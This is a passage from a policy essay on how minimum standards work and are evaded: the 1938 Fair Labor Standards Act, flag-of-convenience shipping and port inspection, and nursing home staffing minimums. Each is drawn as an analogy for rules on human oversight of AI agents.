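In 1916 Congress barred from interstate trade the products of any factory that had employed a child under 14 in the previous 30 days. The ban also applied if children of 14 or 15 had worked there at night, for more than eight hours a day or for more than six days a week. A father whose sons worked in a North Carolina cotton mill sued, and in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four. The majority accepted that local laws could put one state's businesses at a disadvantage, but held that the Constitution gave Congress no "general authority to equalize such conditions". Justice Holmes dissented, arguing that Congress could forbid any part of interstate trade it chose, whatever the effect on the states' own policies.

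Congress next tried taxing companies that employed children, and the Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it, and the states that most needed a federal rule were the least likely to vote for one.

The 1938 Act phased in its wage and hour standards:

| From | Minimum hourly wage | Weekly hours before overtime |
|---|---|---|
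| October 1938 | 25 cents | 44 |
| October 1939 | 30 cents | 42 |
| October 1940 | 30 cents | 40 |
| October 1945 | 40 cents | 40 |

Committees of employers, workers and members of the public could recommend that particular industries move sooner to a minimum wage of up to 40 cents an hour. In October 1939 the textile minimum rose to 32.5 cents everywhere, which was the northern rate under the old cotton code, so southern mills could no longer pay less. Employers could exceed the hours in the table by paying time and a half. The general minimum working age was 16, rising to 18 for dangerous jobs.

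Congress again relied on its power over interstate trade. The Act prohibited shipping goods across state lines if any worker who helped make them had earned less than the minimum or gone without overtime pay. It also prohibited employing people on those terms to make goods for interstate shipment, and required employers to keep records of wages and hours. A mill could not avoid these rules by moving from Massachusetts to Georgia, just as a carmaker cannot avoid California's standards by moving its factory. However, a business could avoid them by selling everything within its own state.

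Prosecutors charged a Georgia lumber manufacturer named Darby with breaking these rules, and the Supreme Court decided his case in February 1941. The Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, the 1918 case in which it had said Congress could not act to prevent unfair competition between states. It now treated preventing such competition as a legitimate federal purpose, and described the Act as aimed at "the suppression of a method or kind of competition", in which goods made under poor labour conditions drive out goods made under better ones.

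### The clause that keeps stricter laws in force

Under section 18 of the Act, employers must still obey any state law or city ordinance that sets a higher minimum wage, a shorter maximum working week or stricter child labour rules. The federal standard is therefore a floor, and an employer subject to two standards must meet whichever protects the worker more.

Unusually, the same section also addresses compliance targeting. It provides that the Act does not justify an employer in cutting a wage already above the minimum or lengthening hours already below the maximum. But the Act attaches no penalty to this sentence, so it removes an excuse for cutting wages without preventing the cuts. A law on AI oversight could include a similar sentence, which would probably be just as hard to enforce.

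Section 18 stops an employer from using federal law as an excuse for ignoring a city's higher standard, but a state legislature can still forbid its cities to set one. A federal law that lets states set higher standards can therefore still allow them to limit the standards their cities set.

### Who wanted the law, and whether cost explains it

High-wage shoe and textile producers in New England and lumber producers in the Northwest supported a federal minimum wage. They already paid more than the proposed minimum, so the law would cost them little and raise the costs of their southern competitors. Many southern manufacturers opposed it. In 1937, nearly half of southern factory workers earned less than the original bill's minimum of 40 cents an hour. Wu quotes a Tennessee congressman who called the law "a tariff against southern goods".

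Cost explains much of the employers' behaviour, as in the earlier example of two firms that paid different amounts for oversight. It also makes their motives hard to determine, because a New England mill owner who wanted to stop being undercut would have supported the same bill as one who wanted to weaken a more efficient southern rival. Reformers who wanted to end child labour also supported the bill, which gave the mill owners the kind of moral allies that Yandle describes.

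Region mattered less than these speeches suggest. In his thesis, *Causes and consequences of American minimum wage legislation, 1911-1947*, Seltzer found no split between North and South in the congressional votes once he allowed for other differences between districts. The strongest influences were the share of workers earning less than the proposed minimum and the legislator's ideology. Southern workers had different interests from their employers. In a February 1938 poll, more southerners favoured the bill than opposed it, and that year supporters of the President's programme won Senate primaries in Alabama and Florida. The bill moved quickly once southern congressmen had seen those results.

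Union leaders disagreed about the law. Sidney Hillman and David Dubinsky, who led two clothing unions, wanted a strong one. William Green and John L. Lewis, who led the country's two big union federations, wanted one that covered only low-paid workers without a union. Most union members earned more than the minimum, so cost does not explain the unions' position. Grossman reports that many union leaders feared that the minimum would become a maximum and that government wage boards would take over bargaining that belonged to unions. *Troubled passage* (Samuel, 2000) argues that these divisions delayed the Act.

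Opponents could not stop the bill but weakened it. Members of Congress proposed 72 amendments, nearly all of them to lower standards, add exemptions or limit enforcement. The bill's initial minimum wage fell from 40 cents an hour to 25.

### What happened to southern industry

The new minimum affected the South far more than the rest of the country. In a 1939 survey that Wu cites, 23% of the southeastern factory workers covered by the Act earned less than 30 cents an hour, compared with about 3% in the Northeast. The law therefore constrained the firms that had been undercutting the others, at least when those firms obeyed it.

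Many employers did not comply with the Fair Labor Standards Act. In the Act's first year, the Labor Department received 32,802 complaints and had 109 inspectors for about 250,000 workplaces, or one for every 2,300. Courts rarely imposed the law's fines and prison terms, and inspectors mostly asked employers to pay back what they owed. A firm that is likely to face nothing worse than repayment loses almost nothing by underpaying its workers until an inspector comes.

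*The Effects of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* (Seltzer 1997) shows that two southern industries responded very differently to the minimum wage. Makers of seamless hosiery replaced workers with machines, and converted or scrapped old equipment. In lumber, employment fell relative to northern and western competitors, although wartime orders and changes in timber supply kept total employment from falling. Many lumber firms continued to pay less than the minimum, either by breaking the law or by limiting themselves to in-state sales, which the minimum did not cover.

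Wu finds that the law reduced manufacturing employment in the South. He compared 1937 with 1939, industry by industry and state by state, and employment fell more where more workers had been earning less than 30 cents an hour. Total wages fell there as well. Average pay rose in many low-wage southern counties, but this was because employment fell even more than total wages. An important weakness of the comparison is that a severe recession began in 1937 and may have hit low-wage industries harder than others. Wu allows for stable differences between industries, but this would not remove the effect of such a recession.

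The rules on hours also had more effect in the South. Costa (1998), in *Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act*, studied wholesale trade, which the Act covered, and retail trade, which it did not. Employers could offset the cost of overtime by lowering the basic wage, but the new minimum wage left southern employers less room to do this, so hours fell further there. The shorter hours did not lead to the extra hiring that the law's supporters had hoped for.

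A common minimum can therefore end a competitive advantage that some workers' jobs depended on. Southern congressmen were partly right about that, even if many of them were mainly defending employers. The closest parallel in AI oversight is probably a small company that competes by charging less and checking its AI systems less. A minimum might put it out of business, and its customers would have to decide whether a safer product was worth the higher price.

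### The workers Congress left out

The original Act covered only about a fifth of the labour force. It excluded farm workers, domestic servants, government employees and the staff of shops and restaurants. These were some of the worst-paid jobs in the country. *The Economic Coverage of the Fair Labor Standards Act*, an early statistical study, gives this as one reason why so few of the workers the Act covered had been earning less than 25 cents an hour. A minimum standard can look easy to meet because it excludes the people who most need it.

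Some of these exclusions fitted the Act's aim of stopping competition between states, since a restaurant in Alabama does not take customers from one in Ohio. But Congress also exempted farms, which sold much of their produce across state lines. Wu suggests that this exemption may have pushed southern workers who lost factory jobs back into farm work, where no minimum applied.

Congress extended the minimum to many farms, restaurants, hotels, hospitals and nursing homes in 1966. This gave most Black workers a federal minimum wage for the first time. Derenoncourt and Montialoux, in *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality*, compared earnings in these industries with earnings in industries that the 1938 Act had covered. The two had moved in parallel until the extension took effect in 1967, when earnings in the newly covered industries jumped by 5.3% relative to the others. About 16% of the workers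 there got a raise, averaging 34%. Before the change, Black workers in these industries earned about 22% less than white workers with similar education, experience and hours, and afterwards the difference was close to zero.

Derenoncourt and Montialoux found almost no effect on employment when they compared states that had no minimum wage law of their own, where the change was largest, with states that had one. Their results rule out a loss of more than 1.6% of jobs for each 10% rise in average pay, or 2.4% for Black workers. They also found almost no job losses in southern laundries, where over a third of workers had been earning less than the new minimum. In *The Economic Impact of a High National Minimum Wage* (2021), Bailey, DiNardo and Stuart also found that wages rose sharply and total employment fell only modestly, but they found some evidence of significantly larger job losses among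 Black men.

The smaller job losses in 1967 make sense if most of the newly covered businesses served local customers, because a minimum wage harms firms less when all their competitors have to meet it too. A southern sawmill had to compete with sawmills in Oregon that already paid more, whereas every laundry in a town had to raise its wages at the same time.

The 1967 data also allow a test for compliance targeting. Many workers who had earned less than the new $1 minimum moved to exactly $1, so low-wage employers did treat the legal figure as a target. Average earnings rose by about as much as Derenoncourt and Montialoux had predicted from the raises at the bottom alone. They would have risen by less if better-paying employers had cut wages toward $1. The union leaders' fear that the minimum would become a maximum therefore did not come true here, probably because an employer that cuts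 wages may lose its staff.

### Machines and foreign factories

Some of the pressure on wages shifted to a form the Act could not regulate, the replacement of workers with machines. A hosiery mill could lawfully avoid the minimum wage by buying a machine to do the work. The workers it replaced would lose their jobs, but this is not a race to the bottom because nobody has to work for less. The equivalent for human oversight is replacing the reviewer with software, as sellers of coding agents have done.

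Production also moved abroad. The Act does not apply to work done in other countries, so a foreign clothing factory can sell to Americans without paying the American minimum. Almost all the clothing that Americans buy is now imported. The Act can explain only a little of this, because wages in the exporting countries were so low that production would probably have moved even without an American minimum. But the national minimum clearly did not protect the textile industry from foreign competitors.

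Congress could also have banned imports of goods made by children. When it passed the 1916 child labour law, it already banned imports of goods made by convicts, and the government cited that ban in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*. A government can attach a condition to the sale of a product wherever the work takes place, but it is hard to check what happens in a foreign factory, or in a foreign data centre where somebody is supposed to be watching an AI agent.

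### Child labour rules since 2021

Between 2021 and early 2024, legislators in 29 states introduced at least 61 bills to weaken child labour laws, and 13 states enacted at least 17, according to State Innovation Exchange's *How States Can Stop the Corporate Campaign to Roll Back Child Labor* (2024). The bills proposed changes such as letting children work longer hours or in dangerous jobs, and ending work permits. State Innovation Exchange campaigns against these changes and blames corporate lobbying for them.

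Arkansas stopped requiring work permits for children under 16 in 2023. Federal law requires no such permit, so the state removed a protection that went beyond the federal minimum. Iowa went below the federal standard the same year by letting 14- and 15-year-olds work until 9 p.m. during the school year, two hours later than federal law allows. An Iowa restaurant that sells across state lines or is large enough to be covered by the federal Act must still send them home at 7 p.m. The federal standard therefore limits how far a state can weaken protections, provided that employers know about it and inspectors enforce it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Child Labor* reports that violations of child labour laws are rising.

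There is little sign that states are competing with each other to loosen child labour rules. Restaurants and supermarkets serve local customers, so they cannot easily move to Arkansas to hire 15-year-olds. The pressure more likely came from local employers who wanted more workers, and they would have had the same reason to lobby even if every other state had kept its rules.

### A minimum that Congress stopped raising

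The Act did not adjust its minimum wage for inflation. After the planned rise to 40 cents, every further increase needed a new vote in Congress. Fishback and Seltzer describe the result as a sawtooth, in which the minimum's purchasing power jumps with each new law and then shrinks as prices rise. Its purchasing power peaked in 1968, and by 2019 the federal minimum bought less than it had in 1950.

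The federal minimum wage last rose in July 2009, to $7.25 an hour. Prices have risen by more than half since then, so it now buys about a third less. To get this reduction, opponents of the minimum wage only had to prevent a vote on raising it, which is much easier than repealing a popular law.

States have filled part of the gap, as the Act allows. They did so in the 1940s too, when wartime inflation made the 40-cent minimum nearly meaningless. Of 77 state wage orders issued between 1942 and 1950, only nine set a rate below 40 cents, and 32 set one of 60 cents or more. State laws became less important in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when the federal minimum was high, and more important again as the federal minimum lost value. About thirty states now require more than $7.25. By 2019 they had 60% of American workers, according to a Congressional Budget Office figure that Fishback and Seltzer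 cite. Several states also raise their minimums automatically as prices rise.

Some states have set minimum wages above the federal rate, which is strong evidence that a federal floor need not become a ceiling. There was no obvious exodus of employers from those states, and many of the businesses with low-paid staff could not have left. But the benefit is uneven. Alabama, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Tennessee have no minimum wage law of their own, and Georgia's minimum is $5.15, so the federal rate is the only effective one for most workers there. These states are in the region where the 1938 Act made the biggest difference. If Congress had set a ceiling instead of a floor, no state could require more than $7.25. Congress has a similar choice between a floor and a ceiling for state laws on frontier AI.

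The old federal minimum of $7.25 an hour has not become the usual wage, even in states that rely on it. Only about 1% of hourly workers in the country earn that or less, because employers have had to offer more to find staff. Companies may face no comparable pressure to improve human oversight of their AI agents. Workers notice when a rival employer pays better, but customers rarely know how carefully a company watches its agents, and outsiders whom an agent might harm have no say in how it is overseen. If a minimum standard for oversight were neglected, companies could therefore go on doing little more than it requires.

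An oversight rule can also become less effective without any change in prices. Suppose a law requires one reviewer for every ten agents, and each agent takes 20 consequential actions an hour. The reviewer has 18 seconds for each action. If faster agents take 200, the reviewer has less than two seconds, and the company still complies. A limit on actions per reviewer would stay effective longer, though legislators would have to revise that too if the actions became harder to judge.

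## Ship registration and inspection in port

International law requires every merchant ship to have a nationality, which it gets by registering in a country and flying that country's flag. That country, called the flag state, must enforce its law on board even if the ship never goes there. Many countries register only ships with some national tie, such as a local owner. An open registry accepts ships without one, so a Greek owner can register a Korean-built ship in Liberia, hire a Filipino crew and sail between Brazil and China. Open registries, like American company law, let owners change the law that binds them without moving the business.

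American owners began moving ships to Panama in 1919, four years after Congress had set minimum standards for sailors' hours, food and safety. Under Panama's flag, owners could pay Japanese wages, which were much lower, and serve alcohol during Prohibition. A former US Secretary of State, Edward Stettinius, designed a rival registry for Liberia in 1948, and within twenty years it was the largest in the world. In 1999 the American company SeaLand saved up to $3.5 million on each of the 28 ships it had registered abroad.

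Older maritime countries joined the competition. Norway opened a second register in 1987 to offer owners better terms than its ordinary one, and Germany and France did much the same. Shipping therefore meets both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a regulatory race, since owners moved in response to the rules and governments changed the rules to influence where owners registered their ships.

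Open registries now dominate the industry. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity on January 1, 2026, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a statistics page from UNCTAD, the UN's trade agency. Greek companies own more capacity than companies from any other country, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

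### Why treaties were not enough

Governments had agreed on international minimum standards for safety and pollution long before 1982. But the flag state was responsible for enforcing them, and it often left inspections to private firms called classification societies, which shipowners pay. A registry that enforced the treaties strictly could lose ships to one that didn't, and an oil spill from one of its ships would probably reach another country's coast.

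The flag state also earns little from each ship. allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) puts the Liberian government's maritime revenue at about $30 million this year. With 6,167 ships on the register, that is less than $5,000 per ship, which gives the government little incentive to pay for inspections in distant ports.

Knapp (2007) writes in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* that weak enforcement of international shipping law created a market for substandard ships and distorted competition. An owner who obeyed the treaties paid for repairs that a competitor could skip.

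A 1986 United Nations treaty would have required a real economic link between a ship and the country whose flag it flies, through either the ship's owners or its crew. The treaty could take effect only if 40 countries with a combined quarter of the world's tonnage joined. The countries with the most tonnage to lose had little reason to sign, and the treaty has never taken effect.

### How port inspection works

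In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, was wrecked off the coast of France and caused an enormous oil spill. Four years later, fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. It now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. The system works as follows:

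1. A shared database gives each ship a risk level, based on facts such as its age, type, flag and past inspections. Low-risk ships can expect an inspection every two or three years, and high-risk ships about every six months.
2. An inspector goes aboard, checks the certificates and looks around the ship, and examines it more thoroughly if something seems wrong.
3. If the faults are dangerous, the port detains the ship until the owner has repaired them, or lets it leave only for an agreed repair yard.
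4. The inspector records the result in the database, where other ports and the public can see it.
5. Every year the members rank flags on a white, grey or black list, according to three years of detentions.
6. Members refuse entry to ships that ports have repeatedly detained, or that fail to go to the repair yard.

The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults during 60% of them and detained 688 ships. Members issued 45 bans between 2023 and 2025.

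Targeting matters because inspecting high-risk ships more often can make neglect unprofitable. Suppose an owner saves $100,000 a year by neglecting maintenance, and a detention would cost $200,000 in lost earnings. If the chance of detention is 32% per inspection, roughly the rate for ships under Cameroon's flag, one inspection a year costs the owner $64,000 on average, so neglect is still profitable. A second inspection raises the average cost to $128,000, which exceeds the savings.

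The ranking treats a detention rate of 7% as acceptable and allows a margin for chance. After *N* inspections, a flag is on the white list if its detentions are no higher than

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

Panama had 5,731 inspections in three years, so its limit was 369 detentions, and it had 338.

| Flag, 2023–2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
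| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 7.8% | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The white list is not very demanding, since Panama qualifies with a rate well above the overall average of 4%. But the Danish figure shows that not all registries have drifted toward the limit.

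The Paris members also rank the classification societies. They held the Norwegian society DNV responsible for faults in 26 detentions from 18,350 inspections and the Bulgarian Register of Shipping for faults in 11 from 273, a rate almost thirty times as high. An owner who picks a lenient certifier therefore risks having the ship detained in port.

### Ships from countries outside a treaty

Several maritime treaties include a rule of "no more favourable treatment", under which a port in a member country must hold a visiting ship to the treaty's standards even if the country where it is registered never agreed to them. Without this rule, owners could avoid the standards by registering their ships in a country that hadn't ratified the treaty.

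The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, in force since 2013, applies this rule to working conditions, including seafarers' contracts, pay, rest and medical care. A ship whose flag state has ratified the convention carries a certificate that inspectors normally accept unless they see signs of trouble. A ship without one can expect a closer inspection, so staying outside the treaty may be a disadvantage. The United States has not ratified the convention, but its coast guard offers American ships a voluntary certificate to show in foreign ports.

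The rule also makes it safer for a country to ratify, because owners gain less by moving their ships' registration to a country that has not ratified. In the two-firm example, support for a minimum standard ended when a rival was not covered by it. The rule largely removes that problem, at least among ships that use members' ports.

Breaches of labour standards made up about a fifth of the faults that Paris inspectors recorded in 2025. In a three-month campaign on wages and contracts in 2024, they detained 30 of 3,863 ships over those issues. The number may be low because most owners comply, but inspectors may also miss breaches, since they rely heavily on paperwork and a captain can falsify a record of rest hours.

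### Did inspections make ships safer?

Shipping has become much safer. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the 1990s. Port inspection is only one possible reason. Over the same period, satellite navigation became common, tankers got double hulls, and oil companies began inspecting ships themselves before hiring them.

*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* covers the equivalent agreement in Asia and the Pacific. It credits inspections with helping to eliminate substandard ships and cites a strong correlation between casualty and detention rates. A correlation between these two trends is weak evidence that inspections helped, because much else was changing at the same time.

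Knapp's study is more informative because it matched 183,000 inspections with records of 11,000 accidents. Inspections measurably affected the probability of very serious accidents, but not of lesser ones. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) examined over 400,000 ship arrivals and concluded that ports could improve safety considerably more by considering accident risk when choosing which ships to inspect. The ships most likely to be detained are often not those most likely to have an accident.

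TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reports that over 70% of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection that year. This figure means little without the share of all ships that went uninspected, and the pandemic had cut inspections sharply.

Detention rates are hard to interpret because they depend on the inspectors as well as the ships. The Paris rate fell from 3.9% in 2017 to 2.9% in 2020, then rose to 4.2% in 2025. Ships may have got worse, or inspectors may have become stricter or better at choosing which ships to board. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a rate of 9.07% for the Black Sea. Knapp found that such regional differences mostly reflect how ports treat faults.

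The registries' record has improved a little. The black list had 14 flags in 2018, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, and has 10 now, while the white list has barely changed. Even this may overstate the improvement, because a flag drops off the lists if its ships have fewer than 30 inspections in three years.

### Why some registries raised their standards

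Port inspection gave owners a reason to care about a registry's reputation. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an international audit. Inspectors stop low-risk ships less often, which helps them keep to schedule. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) describes the largest registries as selling compliance, predictable prices and white-list performance. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each have at most one poor mark out of 19 in a shipowners' association's scorecard.

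Liberia's fleet grew by 8.7% in the first eight months of 2026, and its ships are on average 12.6 years old, compared with 19.5 for Panama's. Panama has tried to improve its fleet by removing ships linked to sanctioned oil and, since last year, refusing to register tankers and bulk carriers older than 15 years. It was still on the Paris MoU's grey list when it removed those ships, according to Lloyd's List.

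Panama's fleet then shrank by 15% this year, but its stricter rules were probably not the main reason. Chinese ports began detaining far more Panamanian ships after Panama took two canal ports away from a Hong Kong company. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* reports that an American regulator accused China of using inspections as punishment. China denied it and said the ships had been involved in incidents with fishing vessels. Many owners changed flags within months. A government that controls access to a large market can evidently get ships to change registries, whatever its reasons.

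### Sanctioned oil and false flags

Port inspection misses ships that avoid the ports. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil, and a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers formed to carry it. Many moved to obscure registries, and others claimed flags they had no right to fly. The Paris MoU warns that such ships can pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, so its inspection system does not cover them.

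The owners were mainly escaping sanctions rather than seeking lower safety standards, but the danger to coastal countries is similar. *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), published by FleetLeaks, a site that tracks sanctioned ships, describes the *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker that ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. The company that owned it no longer existed, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer had come forward to pay for a clean-up estimated at $200 million to $500 million.

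By late November 2026, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had identified 587 ships flying false flags, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Fraudsters set up websites that imitate real registries, and some ships claim the flags of countries with no international registry. The agency adopted registration guidelines in April, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) had described the planned guidelines as non-mandatory.

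European navies and coast guards responded at sea. A warship may board a vessel on the high seas if there is good reason to suspect that the vessel has no nationality, such as a false flag. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) cites a research group's finding that the number of falsely flagged ships in the Russian shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June. No falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil in the following two months, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026).

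Many of the sanctioned ships moved to the Russian flag. That registration is genuine, so they can no longer be boarded on the ground that their flag is false. Robert Lansing Institute's *Russian Flag as a Shield* (2026) treats the move as a deliberate adaptation by Moscow. The worldwide total kept rising partly because other countries are also involved. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) reports that analysts found 278 Iran-linked ships using fake identities between August and early November.

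### How far this applies to AI services

Like a car emission rule, a rule on AI oversight is harder to escape if it applies wherever customers use the service. As in shipping, several governments can share inspection results, so that a seller caught breaking the rule in one country faces closer checks in the others. They can also rank private auditors by the faults they missed that public inspectors later find, which would matter if AI companies choose and pay their own auditors.

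The ranking of flags would be harder to apply to frontier developers, because there are too few of them for reliable statistics. It might work better for firms that sell or use AI agents, since there are many more of them.

A ship has to enter a port to unload, and an inspector can detain it there, but a customer can reach a foreign AI service over the internet or download a model and run it at home. Governments would therefore have to act through app stores, payment companies, cloud providers or business customers. A ship also changes slowly between inspections, while a seller can alter an AI agent's approval settings overnight, so one good inspection is weaker evidence of what customers will be using next month.

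Agents that a company runs internally are even harder to inspect. If a bank runs its agents through a foreign office, as in the earlier example, an inspector at home may see only the decisions and never learn that an agent was involved. The home government can demand records from the bank, but it has much less power over an AI developer that sells nothing in the country. That developer's agents, like a tanker that never enters port, are out of its inspectors' reach.

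## Minimum staffing in nursing homes

American states have set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes for more than 25 years. Researchers have measured how the homes responded, including those that already employed more staff than the law required. Their work is the best available evidence on compliance targeting.

### Hours per resident per day

Most of these minimums require a certain number of nursing hours per resident per day. The regulator divides the total hours that nursing staff work in a day by the number of residents. Of these staff, registered nurses have the most training, followed by licensed practical nurses. Nurse aides, who help residents wash, dress and eat, need only 75 hours of training.

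Federal law asks for little. It requires a licensed nurse on duty at all times, a registered nurse for at least eight hours a day, and otherwise "sufficient" staff. In a home with 100 residents, eight hours comes to less than five minutes each. By 2021, 39 states had minimums of their own, according to Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*

Nursing homes have a strong financial reason to employ fewer people than is safe. Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, supplies about two thirds of their revenue, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Because the state fixes the daily rate, a home cannot charge these residents more for better care, but it keeps whatever it saves. If an hour of care costs $25, a home with 100 residents saves about $456,000 a year by cutting half an hour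 of care per resident per day. Families who pay for care themselves can compare prices more easily than staffing, so a home that hires more nurses may have to charge more for an improvement that few families notice.

Understaffing in nursing homes is not quite a race to the bottom, because a home with a fixed price and poorly informed customers would gain from cutting staff even without rivals. In New Mexico and Vermont, homes in more competitive areas employed more nurses. UCSF's *Policy changes have direct effect on nursing home care* (2007) reports that the states closest to recommended staffing had either higher Medicaid payments or higher staffing minimums, so low public payment is probably part of the problem.

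### More hours, mostly from cheaper staff

Minimum staffing standards raise staffing in nursing homes where it was low. *The Effects of State Minimum Staffing Standards on Staffing, Quality of Care* (Park 2007) uses differences in when states changed their standards between 1998 and 2001 to study their effects. The changes mainly affected homes that had been below or near the new minimum, and Park and Stearns (2009) found that the increases were small even in those homes.

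*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2014) compared California and Ohio with states whose rules did not change. Total nursing hours rose by 5% on average. But the minimums counted an aide's hour the same as a registered nurse's, so homes met them with a less trained mix of staff. Homes also cut indirect care staff, whom the rules did not count. If aides take over some of the cleaning or kitchen work, the official count of nursing hours rises by more than the care does.

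In a 2011 analysis described by the Center for Medicare Advocacy, John Bowblis examined more than 17,000 nursing homes between 1999 and 2004. Stricter minimums raised staffing hours in these homes too, mostly because they hired more aides, but the effect on the mix of staff depended on how heavily a home relied on Medicaid.

Florida used to require nursing homes to provide 3.6 hours of direct care, including 2.5 from nursing assistants. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) reports that a 2022 law lowered the assistants' share to 2 hours and let other staff, such as people who help residents eat, supply 0.6. Nursing homes could then legally meet the 3.6-hour total while replacing some of the assistants' hours with care from less-trained staff.

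### Did residents benefit?

The evidence on health is mixed. Chen and Grabowski found fewer citations for severe violations and improvement in some conditions that need intensive nursing. Bowblis found that residents' health generally improved. But *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (Matsudaira, 2014) found no effect on patients after a 1999 California law raised the minimum from 2.7 to 3.2 hours, even though aide hours rose by 10% on average and by up to 30% at some homes.

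Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. Matsudaira compared California homes that had to hire with those that already complied, so an improvement shared by both groups would not show up. Park found that the use of physical restraints and the number of violations fell at every type of home, including those that did not need to hire. That suggests something besides extra nursing hours was helping. States often raised Medicaid payments around the same time.

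The kind of staff probably also matters. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?* used national data from 1996 to 2005 and found that raising the minimum for licensed nurses by half an hour improved the quality of care by 25%, mainly at the worst homes. Minimums for direct-care staff in general had no significant effect, perhaps because homes found ways around them.

### Did the better homes drift down?

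If homes treat the minimum as a target, staffing should rise in homes below it and fall in homes above it. New Mexico and Vermont are a useful test because neither had a minimum for total nursing hours before New Mexico set one of 2.5 hours in 2000 and Vermont set one of 3.0 hours in 2001. The table covers the 104 homes that stayed open throughout and gives changes relative to the middle group.

| Staffing before the rule | Homes | Average distance from the minimum | Change in daily hours per resident |
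|---|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | 42 | About 0.2 below | +0.31 |
| Up to 10% above | 21 | Slightly above | Comparison group |
| More than 10% above | 41 | About 0.9 above | −0.30 |

The law apparently raised staffing at homes with low staffing and reduced it at homes with high staffing. These changes almost cancel, so the average increase is only about 25 seconds per resident per day if each home counts equally. Looking at the average alone would therefore suggest that the law had done nothing.

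Staffing at the better homes fell but stayed about 0.6 hours above the minimum. These homes also used fewer temporary nurses from agencies, which looks like a deliberate effort to save money. If they had lost permanent staff to other homes, they would probably have used more agency nurses to fill the gaps.

This is weaker evidence of compliance targeting than it first appears. Homes with unusually high staffing in one period tend to have lower staffing in the next, regardless of the law. The fall is also not statistically significant when the analysis allows each state its own trend. There is also no evidence that residents suffered. Physical restraints became less common at these homes, and so did contractures, a stiffening of the joints that staff can prevent by moving residents regularly.

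Chen and Grabowski used comparison states, which offer some protection against such false signals, and found a similar pattern. The quarter of homes with the most staff cut their aide hours, while the quarter with the least added both aides and registered nurses. Together, the two sets of results make it likely that some well-staffed homes cut staffing after a minimum took effect, but not that they cut it all the way to the minimum.

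The results were more encouraging in California, which in 2018 raised its total minimum from 3.2 hours to 3.5 and added a separate minimum of 2.4 for aides. According to Bowblis and Brunt, California homes added 0.184 hours in total, or 4.8%, compared with homes in neighbouring states. This implies that the average home provided about 3.8 hours before the change, so it was already above the new minimum when it added hours. Some of the best-staffed homes could still have cut hours, because an average would not show this.

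The 1967 extension of the minimum wage is still the clearest case of firms staying above a minimum. Better-paying employers probably risked losing staff if they cut wages, but frail nursing home residents cannot leave as easily as those workers could.

In California, only about 70% of homes met the new minimum for aides, and 90% met the one for total hours. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) reports that in the few studies on the subject, most serious violations by nursing homes never led to a fine. Whether a home paid a fine often depended more on which state it was in than on the quality of its care.

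### The federal rule of 2024

In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates nursing homes, issued *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024). The rule would have required a registered nurse on site around the clock and 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day. In a home with 100 residents, that means 14 or 15 people on each eight-hour shift. At least 0.55 of the 3.48 hours would have had to come from registered nurses and at least 2.45 from aides (CMS, 2024). The requirements were due to take effect in stages between 2026 and 2029.

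Advocates for residents thought the number was too low. Consumer Voice's *Final Rule Summary* cites a study in which homes needed 4.2 hours to keep delayed and missed care below 10%. It also stresses that the rule was "a minimum and not a ceiling", because homes would still have to staff above it if their residents needed more. In 2016, however, CMS had declined to set such a minimum, partly out of concern that homes would staff only to that level.

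The industry objected mainly that homes could not find or afford the staff. The head of its largest association said the "unrealistic" mandate threatened to close homes and displace residents, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Texas Judge Vacates Nursing Home Staffing Mandates* (2025). The association and the state of Texas sued.

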